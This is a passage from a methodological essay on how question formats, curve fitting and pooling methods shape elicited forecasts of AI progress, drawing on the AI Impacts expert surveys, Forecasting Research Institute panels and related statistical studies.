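Nobody appears to have tested whether starting people with a one-humped curve makes them leave out a second hump. The score of 37 for two-humped targets is not evidence that it does, because that tool could not draw two humps and the workers were copying a picture. A good test would give people evidence that supports a two-humped belief, randomly assign them to start with a blank screen, one hump or two humps, and compare how much probability they put on the far hump. Metaculus could provide a first indication by counting how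 many forecasters ever add a second curve to their AI forecasts.

### Asking about the jump separately

Instead of hoping that forecasters will add the second hump, a researcher can ask for it. In the split method, the forecaster gives the probability p of a jump, then one distribution for X if the jump happens and another if it does not. The researcher mixes them:

P(X > x) = p × P(X > x if jump) + (1 − p) × P(X > x if no jump)

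The main benefit is that the forecaster no longer has to judge the far tail directly. The 95% quantile of the whole distribution, 32 hours, is the median of the jump curve, and the 99% quantile, 78 hours, is the jump curve's 90% quantile. People still tend to set 90% quantiles too low, but estimating one is easier than judging an event with a 1% chance.

Splitting the question can also show why forecasters disagree, or reveal a disagreement that the full curve hides. Suppose one forecaster gives a jump a 10% chance and, if it happens, an even chance of passing 32 hours. Another gives a jump a 5% chance but is sure it would pass 32 hours. Both put 5% of their probability above 32 hours, but if they learned that a jump had begun, the first would raise that figure to 50% and the second to 100%.

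*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used this design with economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, forecast the US economy under each, and also made overall forecasts. The experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress. Overall forecasts alone could not have separated these two sources of disagreement.

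The split works only if everyone can tell afterwards whether a jump happened. The branches of the running example overlap, so an outcome of 12 hours could be a very good year on the old trend or a small jump. A researcher could define a jump as any outcome above 16 hours. The forecaster would then give a probability of 8.6% for a jump and a curve for outcomes above 16 hours, with a median of 36 hours.

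Metaculus offers this format as conditional continuous questions. The forecaster enters two distributions for a question such as when people will reach Mars, one for if the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether SpaceX will reach orbit, is "yes" and one for if it is "no". Once the yes-or-no question has an answer, Metaculus annuls the branch that did not come true without scoring it. If a jump has a 10% chance, there is a 90% chance that nobody will find out how good the jump curves were, so forecasters have little reason to spend time on them.

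People also confuse the probability of one thing given another with the probability of both. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of a jump, and a 50% chance that X passes 32 hours if there is one. When asked for the second number, the forecaster might say 5%, which is the chance that both happen. The researcher would then multiply 5% by 10% and record 0.5%, a tenth of what the forecaster believes. Reading the result back to the forecaster would catch the mistake.

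### The expert panel's dates for artificial general intelligence

The split method also suits questions about dates, because an event may never happen. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will not reach some level this century would have to choose a year after 2100 as the 90% quantile for the date.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave dates, assuming this happens.

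The median expert gave the event a probability of 80%. The median dates, conditional on it happening, were 2039 for the 25% quantile, 2050 for the 50% quantile and 2065 for the 75% quantile. Multiplying these percentages by 0.8 gives overall probabilities of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

| Date | Probability by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall probability by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
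| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the probability of AGI by 2050 is 40%, and it reaches 50% around 2057 if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. The institute's summary gives 2050 as the median date, which readers could easily mistake for the year by which experts think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so the overall probability by 2047 is 40%.

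These conversions are approximate because they combine group medians. Suppose three panellists give probabilities of 80%, 95% and 30% that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, probabilities of 10%, 25% and 40% that it arrives by 2039. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But the panellists' overall probabilities of AGI by 2039 are 8%, 24% and 12%, with a median of 12%. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each panellist's two probabilities before taking the median.

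### How naming a jump can make it seem likelier

Asking everyone about a jump may also make them overrate it. Support theory, which Tversky and his fellow psychologist Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, holds that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

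s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support. A description that names specific cases usually gets more support than a general one that covers the same cases, because it reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise have passed over.

Suppose "no jump" has 9 units of support and "a jump" has half a unit, so the forecaster gives the jump about a 5% chance. The researcher rewrites the question to mention a new training method, a much larger model, and AI that speeds up its own development. If this raises the support for a jump to 1 unit, the answer rises to 10%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new.

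The pull towards equal shares works in the same direction. With a weight of 0.2 on equal shares, a forecaster who believes a jump has a 10% chance would answer 18% to a two-outcome question. Combining that answer with the jump curve gives a 9% chance of passing 32 hours, when the forecaster believes 5%. The five-bracket question gave 8%, so splitting the question would not have reduced the distortion.

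Naming the jump corrects an omission if forecasters would otherwise have recalled a few ordinary years and left jumps out, as naïve sampling implies, but it inflates their answer if they had already allowed for one. A researcher can limit the inflation by also naming ways that progress could stall. In the example above, if this raised the support for "no jump" from 9 units to 11.5, the jump's estimated probability would fall from 10% to 8%.

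It also helps to ask for the whole curve before anyone has mentioned a jump, and then ask the split questions. If a forecaster's first curve puts a 0.12% probability above 32 hours but their split answers imply 5%, the researcher can show them both figures and ask which one they believe.

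## Experiments that compare the formats

The clearest way to find out how a format affects answers is to ask similar people about the same quantity in different formats. If the researcher assigns the formats at random, a large difference between the groups' answers must come from the format.

### Fixing the value or fixing the probability

In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) compared threshold questions, which fix the value, with quantile questions, which fix the probability. Their quantile method used a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector that a pointer has a known chance of landing on. Suppose the sector covers 5% of the wheel. An interviewer asks the forecaster in the running example whether they would rather bet on the pointer landing there or on X passing 20 hours. The interviewer then changes the number of hours until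 the two bets look equally good to the forecaster, at 32 hours. With the threshold method, the interviewer would keep the 32 hours fixed and change the probability until the bets looked equally good, at 5%.

Abbas and colleagues found a "slight but consistent superiority" for fixing the value. People's answers were more often in a consistent order, and the estimated quantiles were more accurate and precise. The method was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it.

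In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues recommend the opposite. They recruited 1,147 people online and gave them sets of six forecasting questions over five surveys. One question was about the price of a dollar in rubles on 31 May 2024. In the bracket format, participants divided 100% among five ranges, from "less than 80" to "95 or more". In the quantile format, they gave the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles. Everyone answered two of the sets twice, once in each format, with the other three sets in between.

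Zhu and colleagues wanted to know whether the same people did well on different questions. They measured this with Cronbach's alpha, which is near 0 when people's scores on different questions are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together. If the scores on k questions have an average correlation of r with each other, and vary equally,

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Alpha ranged from 0.06 to 0.56 for brackets and from 0.54 to 0.76 for quantiles. With six questions, these values imply an average correlation between two questions of 0.01 to 0.18 for brackets and 0.16 to 0.35 for quantiles. At the median values of alpha, a tournament would need about 15 bracket questions to rank forecasters as reliably as six quantile questions.

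Scores also predicted later performance better in the quantile format. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first survey and in the last was 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for brackets. In the quantile format, accuracy in the three middle surveys explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in the first and last, compared with 17% in the bracket format.

A simulation suggests why brackets did so badly. Good and mediocre forecasters got similar bracket scores when the outcome was close to what everyone expected. When the outcome was a surprise, the only perfect scores went to poor forecasters who had happened to put extreme probabilities on the right bracket. A jump would be such a surprise. If X passed 32 hours, a forecaster who had put 100% in the top bracket would get a perfect score, while one who had put a sensible 5% there would get a bad one.

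### Why the two results are compatible

Abbas and colleagues judged the answers, whereas Zhu and colleagues judged how well the scores identified skilled people. A format can give slightly less accurate answers and still rank forecasters more consistently. The tasks also differed. Abbas's participants compared bets against a wheel, one point of the distribution at a time, while Zhu's typed five numbers into a form. The alternative to the wheel was a series of cumulative probabilities rather than a set of brackets.

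Both studies found that people made more ordering errors when they had to supply values. According to *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, errors and signs of confusion were more common in the quantile format. Some participants entered their five values in descending order, and others entered values that rose and then fell, as though they were sketching a bell curve.

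Such confusion could explain some of the format's reliability. Someone who misreads the question will probably misread it in every survey and score badly each time, which makes the scores more consistent for reasons unrelated to forecasting skill. But confusion is unlikely to explain all of the reliability. When Zhu and colleagues divided participants into ten groups by their accuracy in the middle surveys, median accuracy on the other questions fell steadily from the best group to the worst, so the scores also separated people who had presumably understood the task.

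The two formats also had different scoring rules, which weakens the comparison. Bracket answers got an ordinal Brier score, which penalises probability more the further it lies from the bracket that occurs. That score depends only on which bracket the outcome falls in, so 33 hours and 300 hours would count the same. Quantile answers got an S-score. Some of the difference in reliability may therefore come from the scoring rules rather than the way people answered. Different brackets might also have given different results, as they did in the inflation experiment that *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (2024) re-examines.

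Neither study settles which format describes tails better. Across the 30 questions in Zhu's five sets, a well-calibrated forecaster would expect only one or two outcomes above their 95% quantiles. Scores on so few extreme outcomes provide little evidence about the quality of tail forecasts, and a forecaster can be consistently wrong about the tail. As with Cooke's test questions, the trend-only forecaster could score slightly better in most years, so an organiser who chose people by reliable scores could end up with a panel that never forecasts a jump.

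### AI researchers asked for dates or for probabilities

The largest test on AI questions is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts first ran in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes that round of 352 researchers. Some gave the year by which an event had a certain probability, and others gave the probability that it would happen by a certain year. The formats are logically equivalent, but they produced different forecasts on every prediction question and in the pilot studies. Researchers expected events later when they were given the year and asked for the probability. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports the same pattern among workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

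*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the much larger 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and randomly assigned each to one format for the whole survey. Half answered quantile questions, giving the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half answered threshold questions, giving the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. One question used 40 years instead of 50 because the organisers repeated a mistake from an earlier round to keep the rounds comparable.

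Two of the milestones described complete automation. The first is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second when machines can do the same for every occupation. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the answers as they were before any curve fitting. The table gives the medians.

| | Every task | Every occupation |
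| --- | --- | --- |
| **Quantile questions** | | |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| **Threshold questions** | | |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

For every task, the researchers gave a 50% chance within 20 years in the quantile format and a 30% chance in the threshold format, where the chance reached 50% only at 40 years. The chance reached 10% at 5 years in the quantile format and at 10 years in the threshold format. The curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to the answers show a similar ratio, reaching 50% at 17 years in the quantile format and 34 in the threshold format.

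The early tail of these distributions matters most to someone worried about a sudden leap. The threshold group gave machines a 10% chance of doing every task within 10 years. The quantile group did not answer that question directly, but linear interpolation between its medians at 5 and 20 years implies a probability of about 23%, or 30% with a logarithmic scale for the years. The estimated chance of very early success was therefore two to three times as high with the quantile format.

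The gap also appears for narrower jobs. Half of the threshold group gave AI a 50% chance or less of being able to replace a retail salesperson by 2043, while about 85% of the quantile group put the date with a 50% chance at 2043 or earlier. The threshold group's median probability for 2073 was 90%, while at least 85% of the quantile group put the date with a 90% chance before 2073.

Grace and colleagues gave the two formats equal weight and got a combined 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047. That is 24 years after the survey, compared with 17 years in one format and 34 in the other. The combined date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 round. The choice of format therefore made a bigger difference than fourteen months of unusually eventful news, including the launch of ChatGPT. The news still affected the answers in both formats, since even the later date was earlier than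 the combined 2022 forecast.

The researchers made these forecasts in October 2023, more than three years ago. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts' forecasts over the last 18 months were too slow. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* lists the results as "coming soon". Reviews such as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) have therefore had to keep using the 2023 results.

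### Every task or every occupation

The wording of the event affected forecasts even more than the format did. In the combined forecast, the chance of automating every task reached 50% by 2047, but the chance of automating every occupation didn't reach 50% until 2116, 69 years later. The gap was 77 years in the 2016 round and 104 years in the 2022 round.

These dates are hard to make sense of as beliefs about the world. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one complicated task, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should already be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Yet the researchers asked about tasks gave a 30% chance within 20 years, while those asked about occupations gave 2%. When both format and wording differed, one randomly chosen group of AI researchers gave complete automation an even chance within 20 years, while another gave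 it a 10% chance within 50.

Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they point out other differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Researchers who got the occupations question had also just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated (most often computer and mathematical work). Having a hard case in mind may have pushed their dates back. Some may have thought that occupations involve physical work and tasks do not, or estimated when companies would adopt the machines, although the question said to consider only feasibility.

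An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one factor at a time. Until someone runs it, the 69-year gap measures only their combined effect.

Most readers hear about only one of the dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither. The 2026 review mentions the gap, but it describes the earlier milestone as machines that match an ordinary person in most professions. That looser definition comes from an older survey and makes a long gap look reasonable, whereas the gap is puzzling under the definition that AI Impacts used.

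### How the survey asked about leaps and catastrophes

The survey also had three questions about what would happen once machines could do every task. One presented the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median researcher judged the argument about as likely as not to be broadly correct. Other researchers gave a median 20% chance of explosive technological progress two years after machines could do every task, and others gave a median 10% chance that AI would by then be vastly better than people at all tasks. These medians barely changed between 2016 and 2023.

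The three events are different. The argument for an explosion can be broadly correct even if none comes within two years, and progress can speed up without AI becoming vastly better at everything. But someone looking for experts' view of a sudden leap could quote 10%, 20% or about 50% from the same survey, so each figure should be given with the wording of its question.

The answers about human extinction were more clearly inconsistent. One group estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Yet the median was 5% for the broad event and 10% for the special case, the same as in 2022. Support theory predicts an error in this direction,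 because a specific story like loss of control brings to mind reasons it could happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect than a doubling. When it gave the public examples of rare events and asked for a "1-in-X chance", the answers changed by a factor of nearly a million. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to AI researchers to some degree, but AI Impacts doubts that it would be large. Someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to type a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers also gave answers well above 10%, which are difficult to interpret as attempts to express a tiny number. And researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI gave figures similar to or higher than those of other researchers. If reflection made people think in smaller numbers, one would expect their figures to be lower.

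These are good reasons to think that respondents don't enter 5% merely out of habit, but they don't show that respondents would still answer 5% if the question were asked differently.

### Possible causes of the gap in dates

Overprecision doesn't fit the difference between quantile and threshold answers. It would pull the 10% and 90% dates towards the 50% date and leave the 50% date roughly where it was. In the survey, the quantile group's 10% and 50% dates were both half as far away as the threshold group's, so the lower half of the distribution was closer but no narrower in proportion.

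The pull towards equal shares doesn't explain the difference either. Dates 10, 20 and 40 years away divide the future into four periods, so equal shares would produce answers of 25%, 50% and 75%. The quantile group's medians imply almost exactly those probabilities. If the threshold group held the same beliefs, the pull would have barely changed its answers, but it answered 10%, 30% and 50%.

A more promising explanation is that a quantile question has an answer only if the event will eventually become as likely as the question specifies. A researcher who thinks there is a 60% chance that machines will ever do every occupation has no date for 90%. The survey had no "never" option, but some people typed "never" or "infinity" anyway, and the analysts replaced these answers with 100 million years. The mean date for a 90% chance of automating every occupation was about a million years away, which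 is what would result if one person in a hundred typed "never". Others with similar doubts may have given an ordinary date because they thought the question required one. This would make the quantile answers too early, particularly at 90%. It can't easily explain the difference at 10%, because few people would doubt that the event will ever be even 10% likely.

The years in the threshold questions may also have served as hints. Someone who reads "within 10, 20 and 40 years" could conclude that the organisers consider these short, medium and long waits. Someone who has to supply the years might start with a small round number, such as 5, and work upwards. Both effects would produce a gap in the right direction. Researchers could test this by asking some people about 5, 10 and 20 years and others about 20, 40 and 80, then checking whether the two groups give the same probabilities for 20 years.

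### A survey that found no gap in the medians

The effect does not appear in every survey. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024, using the same two formats to ask when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it would perceive or feel things from its own point of view. After fitting a distribution to each person's answers, they found no significant difference between the formats in the median forecast (p = 0.88).

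| AI researchers' median answers | |
| --- | --- |
| **Quantile questions** | |
| Date with a 10% chance | 2030 |
| Date with a 50% chance | 2050 |
| Date with a 90% chance | 2100 |
| **Threshold questions** | |
| Chance that it exists now (2024) | 1% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% |

The two formats agree well on early dates but not on late ones. The quantile answers imply a probability of 18% to 24% by 2034, close to the threshold group's 25%. Researchers gave a 90% chance by 2100 in one format and 70% in the other. The public gave a 90% chance by 2075 in the quantile format but only 60% by 2100 in the threshold format.

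The finding about medians also relies heavily on the fitted curves. The threshold question had no date between 2034 and 2100, so the year in which the chance reached 50% had to come from the curve. A straight line through the researchers' group medians reaches 50% in 2071, while a line on a logarithmic scale of years since the survey reaches it in 2055. The quantile group's date of 2050 is five years earlier than the logarithmic estimate and 21 years earlier than the straight-line one.

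Dreksler and colleagues warn that people answering the quantile questions could not choose "never", which may have made their dates too early. In a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience, and the median researcher gave 10%. At least half of the public therefore gave a 75% chance or less that AI would ever have it, but the quantile question required them to name a date by which the chance would reach 90%.

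Both surveys show the gap at the far end, but only the automation survey shows the gap in the early tail. The surveys differed in the event, the dates offered and the wording, and any of these could be the reason. Correcting every threshold forecast about AI by a factor of two would therefore be a mistake.

### Why nobody knows which format is more accurate

Grace and colleagues say of both the 2016 and the 2023 rounds that they don't know which format gives better forecasts. The eventual outcome won't be strong evidence for either format. If machines can do every task by 2043, that will favour the quantile group's 50% over the threshold group's 30% by a factor of 1.7, and if they can't, it will favour the threshold group by a factor of 1.4.

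The survey's smaller milestones are more useful. The 2023 edition covered 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, and collected about 250 forecasts for each, split between the formats. As AI reaches these milestones, AI Impacts could score the two groups' forecasts and compare them.

However, the milestones are not independent. If AI progresses faster than researchers expected, they will tend to come early together, and whichever format gives earlier dates will look more accurate on nearly all of them. Todd's finding that experts have recently underestimated the pace of progress suggests that the quantile format would do better in such a comparison today, but so might a format that subtracted ten years from every answer. If AI had slowed down instead, the threshold format would have looked more accurate, even if people had answered the questions in the same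 way.

A fairer experiment would use many unrelated quantities, including some that rose much faster than expected, and score every format the same way. It could also extend the test for a missing second hump to all the formats.

Before anyone runs these tests, researchers can ask the same person to answer in both formats. AI Impacts gave each participant only one format, to avoid confusion, so nobody could notice a contradiction in their own answers. By showing forecasters such contradictions, researchers may also learn whether they had forgotten the jump or had merely typed a number that felt small.

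The table sets out what each format tends to do to the estimated tail and how good the evidence is.

| Format | Effect on the tail | Quality of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold questions | Gave less weight to early automation than quantile questions did; very small probabilities can change enormously with the scale and examples | Good for the 2023 survey, with random assignment of 2,778 researchers, but Dreksler and colleagues found no such difference in the early tail; weak on accuracy |
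| Bracket questions | Tend to raise small probabilities and depend on the choice of brackets; an open top bracket hides the size of a jump | Good for inflation, with several randomised experiments, though one found little effect in the tail; no direct test on AI jumps |
| Quantile questions | Usually place the outer values too close to the median, but brought the dates for automation forward; hide jumps less likely than the highest quantile can show | Strong for overprecision in general; good for the 2023 dates, whose cause is unknown |
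| Full-curve questions | Depend on the tool; histograms preserved extremes better than stated quantiles, and a single bell curve can't show a second hump | Good for copying distributions that people have just seen; weak for forecasts |
| Separate questions about the jump | Stop forecasters from leaving the jump out, but may inflate its probability | Indirect, from support theory and experiments on wording; no direct comparison on AI |

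## From a few answers to one combined curve

Most surveys collect only a few numbers from each person, but their users want a whole distribution, usually one for the whole panel. The analyst fits a curve to each person's answers and then pools the curves into one. Either step can cut the estimated chance of a jump by a factor of more than a hundred, even if nobody's views have changed.

### What a fitted curve adds

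A set of quantiles contains no information about values below the lowest quantile or above the highest, as Wadsworth and Niemi (2025) point out in *Quantile Forecast Matching with a Bayesian Quantile Gaussian Process Model*. The analyst's choice of curve determines the shape of the distribution in those two tails.

Suppose the forecaster in the running example gives only quartiles, and the analyst fits a lognormal to 3.0 and 6.5 hours. The quartiles of a bell curve lie 0.674 standard deviations either side of its centre, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

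(ln 6.5 − ln 3.0) / (2 × 0.674) = 0.57

The fit looks excellent, with a median of 4.4 hours instead of 4.3, but it leaves out the jump.

Other curves fit the same quartiles equally well. The table compares the lognormal with two heavier-tailed curves, the logistic and the Cauchy, both fitted on a logarithmic scale.

| | 95% quantile (hours) | 99% quantile (hours) | Chance of passing 32 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
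| The forecaster's belief | 32 | 78 | 5% |
| Lognormal | 11 | 17 | 0.03% |
| Logistic, in log hours | 12 | 22 | 0.36% |
| Cauchy, in log hours | 51 | about 970,000 | 6% |

The Cauchy curve comes close at 32 hours by luck. Its 99% quantile is a task that would take one person nearly 500 years of full-time work.

Gosling (2018) makes the same point in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, and adds that asking for the 10% and 90% quantiles does little to narrow the choice of curve. Experts can often judge probabilities only to the nearest five percentage points. If the analyst allows for this imprecision, practically any symmetric curve with a single peak still fits all five answers.

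### Curves that pass through every stated point

A lognormal has two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't match three quantiles exactly. Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025), in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, review families of curves designed to pass through the stated points. The most flexible is the metalog. It starts from the logistic curve, whose quantiles are a centre plus a multiple of L = ln(p / (1 − p)), and lets both the centre and the multiple vary with p. With five terms, the formula is

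Q(p) = a₁ + a₂L + a₃(p − 0.5)L + a₄(p − 0.5) + a₅(p − 0.5)²

Each stated quantile gives one linear equation in the metalog's coefficients, so five quantiles determine five coefficients. With 10 to 15 terms, a metalog can approximate almost any shape.

The equations always have a solution, but it may not be a valid distribution. For the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles in the running example (1.8, 3.0, 4.3, 6.5 and 32 hours), the solution puts the 1% quantile at 3.1 hours, which is above the 5% quantile. The analyst then has to accept an approximate fit or change the scale. Here, fitting the logarithm of the hours gives a valid curve through all five points.

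Above the 95% quantile, however, the curve is still a guess. It gives a 99% quantile of about 250 hours, compared with the forecaster's 78. Far into the upper tail, it behaves like a power law with an exponent of 1 / (a₂ + a₃/2), or about 0.75. A power law with an exponent below 1 has an infinite mean, which the forecaster's five answers don't rule out. An analyst who used this curve would therefore report an infinite average time horizon for a forecaster whose own average is 8.2 hours.

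Simpler families have the same problem. The Myerson distribution takes a median and two quantiles placed symmetrically around it, such as the quartiles, but the analyst also chooses a "kernel", which sets how thick the tails are. Three of the kernels that Perepolkin and colleagues describe give probabilities of 0.2%, 0.9% and 1.4% above 32 hours when fitted to the running example's quartiles.

They suggest asking the expert for one more quantile, further out, and switching to a heavier-tailed family if the curve falls short of it. In the running example, this reveals the error but does not fix it. The forecaster would put the 95% quantile at 32 hours, but even the heaviest-tailed of the three curves gives only 16, because a heavier tail does not produce a separate hump. A weighted sum of two lognormals would fit this forecaster's beliefs better, and asking about the jump separately gives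 the weight and both curves directly.

### Why bad fits hardly moved the survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution, a two-parameter curve for positive quantities, to each answer in its 2023 survey. Each researcher had given three points on a curve of probability against time and never saw the fitted curve. The analysts needed whole curves to combine answers from the survey's two formats.

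Adamczewski checked the fits and judged more than 15% of them to be extremely poor. One researcher had given a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. That raises the odds from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1, a factor of 777.

He blames the measure of error. The analysts had chosen each curve to minimise the sum of squared differences between stated and fitted probabilities, which treats a ten-point miss the same everywhere. Moving a researcher from 90% to 99.98% costs no more than moving one from 50% to 60%. When the gamma could not match all three points, it therefore tended to fit two of them well and abandon the 10% or the 90% point. Adamczewski refitted the curves with the logarithmic loss,

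−Σ [pᵢ ln qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ)]

where pᵢ is the stated probability and qᵢ the fitted one. Compared with the best possible fit, this penalises the first of those two errors more than 25 times as heavily as the second, and the extreme misses disappeared. He also tried flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither change had much effect on the combined forecast.

Adamczewski says he does not fully understand why, but much of the reason is that the combined forecast was an average of probabilities, and the 777-fold error is only ten percentage points. Even if the fits for 15% of the researchers had errors of that size in the same year and the same direction, the average would move by 1.5 points. In practice, the errors fall in different years, some cancel out, and most of the fits were acceptable.

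This is reassuring about the middle of the combined curve but not about its tails. A shift of 1.5 percentage points barely changes a probability of 50% but greatly changes one of 2%. Suppose ten people all held the belief in the running example and an analyst fitted a lognormal to each person's quartiles. The panel's median would move from 4.3 to 4.4 hours, while its probability of a value above 32 hours would fall from 5% to 0.03%.

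### One dissenter on a panel of ten

Suppose all ten members of a panel have supplied full curves, so no fitting is needed. Nine are sure that progress will follow the trend branch of the running example, and the tenth is sure it will follow the jump branch.

The commonest way to pool them is to average their probabilities. If pᵢ is forecaster i's probability that X passes some length x, the panel's probability is

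(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Statisticians call this the linear pool. The analyst could instead take the median of the pᵢ at each length, or average the quantiles, so that the panel's 95% quantile is the mean of its members' 95% quantiles. Another option is the geometric mean of odds. It turns each probability into odds, oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ), and combines them as

(o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

These methods give very different results for this panel.

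| Pooling method | Median (hours) | 95% quantile (hours) | Chance of passing 32 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of probabilities | 4.3 | 32 | 5% |
| Median of probabilities | 4.0 | 9.1 | 0.002% |
| Mean of quantiles, in log hours | 4.9 | 11.6 | 0.016% |
| Mean of quantiles, in hours | 6.8 | 18.3 | 0.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.9 | 10.5 | 0.005% |

Averaging probabilities reproduces the running example exactly, so the company would still build the faster patching process if the loss were more than 20 times the cost of the process. The loss would have to be more than 6,000 times the cost if quantiles were averaged in log hours, and more than 60,000 times if the median were used.

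The dissenter has no effect on the median. It would still be 0.002% if three more members joined the dissenter, but would rise to 50% once six of the ten expected a jump. Adamczewski finds the median convenient because taking it across probabilities or across dates gives the same curve. He rates his confidence that it improves on averaging as "very low".

Averaging quantiles turns the two humps into one. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates this with two bell curves centred on 1 and 3. Averaging their probabilities keeps both peaks, whereas averaging their quantiles gives a single bell curve between them. If the panel were split five to five, the averaged quantiles in log hours would centre on 11.3 hours. The trend camp gives only a 2% chance of exceeding that, and the jump camp only a 7% chance of falling short. Averaging in hours instead of log hours also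 changes the result, making passing 32 hours about 30 times as likely.

The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to extreme probabilities than the ordinary average is. In Adamczewski's example, one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%. Lowering the second answer to 0.1% reduces the ordinary average only from 5.5% to 5.05%, but it reduces the geometric mean of odds from 3.2% to 1.0%. The larger drop is reasonable if the second forecaster can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, but harmful if they are overconfident.

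The method failed on the AI survey because many researchers answered 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the pooled probability 0%, and a panel with both 0% and 100% answers has no pooled probability. Adamczewski could make the method work only by replacing the most extreme answers with milder ones. When he raised all answers below 10% to 10% and lowered all answers above 90% to 90%, the result roughly matched the ordinary average. He finds that much distrust of extreme answers excessive for a survey that itself asked for dates at 10% and 90%.

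### Mean and median in the survey

How the answers are pooled matters most for early dates. Among researchers who gave the chance of automating every occupation within ten years, the median answer was 0% and the mean was 6%. For 20 years, the figures were 2% and 12%. For automating every task within ten years, they were 10% and 18%. These are raw answers, so curve fitting did not cause the gap. A minority expected very early automation, and their answers raised the mean but had little effect on the median.

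For each of the six milestones Adamczewski plotted, the median curve began below the mean and later rose above it, so the median always gave the more concentrated forecast. Opinion was particularly polarised on the automation of every occupation. By 2100, one large group of fitted curves was close to 0% and another was close to 100%. Even by 2500, when most were close to 100%, a sizeable minority still held the average down, so the averaged curve does not reach an 80% chance until 2843.

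### Which pool is better calibrated

If every forecaster is well calibrated, averaging their probabilities gives a curve that is too wide. In *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, Krüger (2024) calculates the excess width for a family of scoring rules that includes squared error.

The panel of ten shows how it works. Measured in doublings from one hour, nine members expect 2, one expects 5, and the pooled mean is 2.3. Disagreement, D, is the average squared distance of the members' means from the pooled mean:

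D = 0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 2.7² = 0.81

The variance of the pooled curve is the members' average variance plus D, the variance of their means. But the squared error of the pooled mean is always D less than the average squared error of the members' means. If X turns out to be 2 doublings, the members' average squared error is 0.9 and the pool's is 0.09. If X is 5, they are 8.1 and 7.29. The difference is D, or 0.81, in both cases. So when the members' variances match their expected squared errors on average, the pooled curve's variance overstates the expected squared error of its mean by 2D.

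Averaging quantiles gives a narrower curve than averaging probabilities. Krüger proves that with calibrated forecasters, even this narrower curve is somewhat too wide on average and is not fully calibrated.

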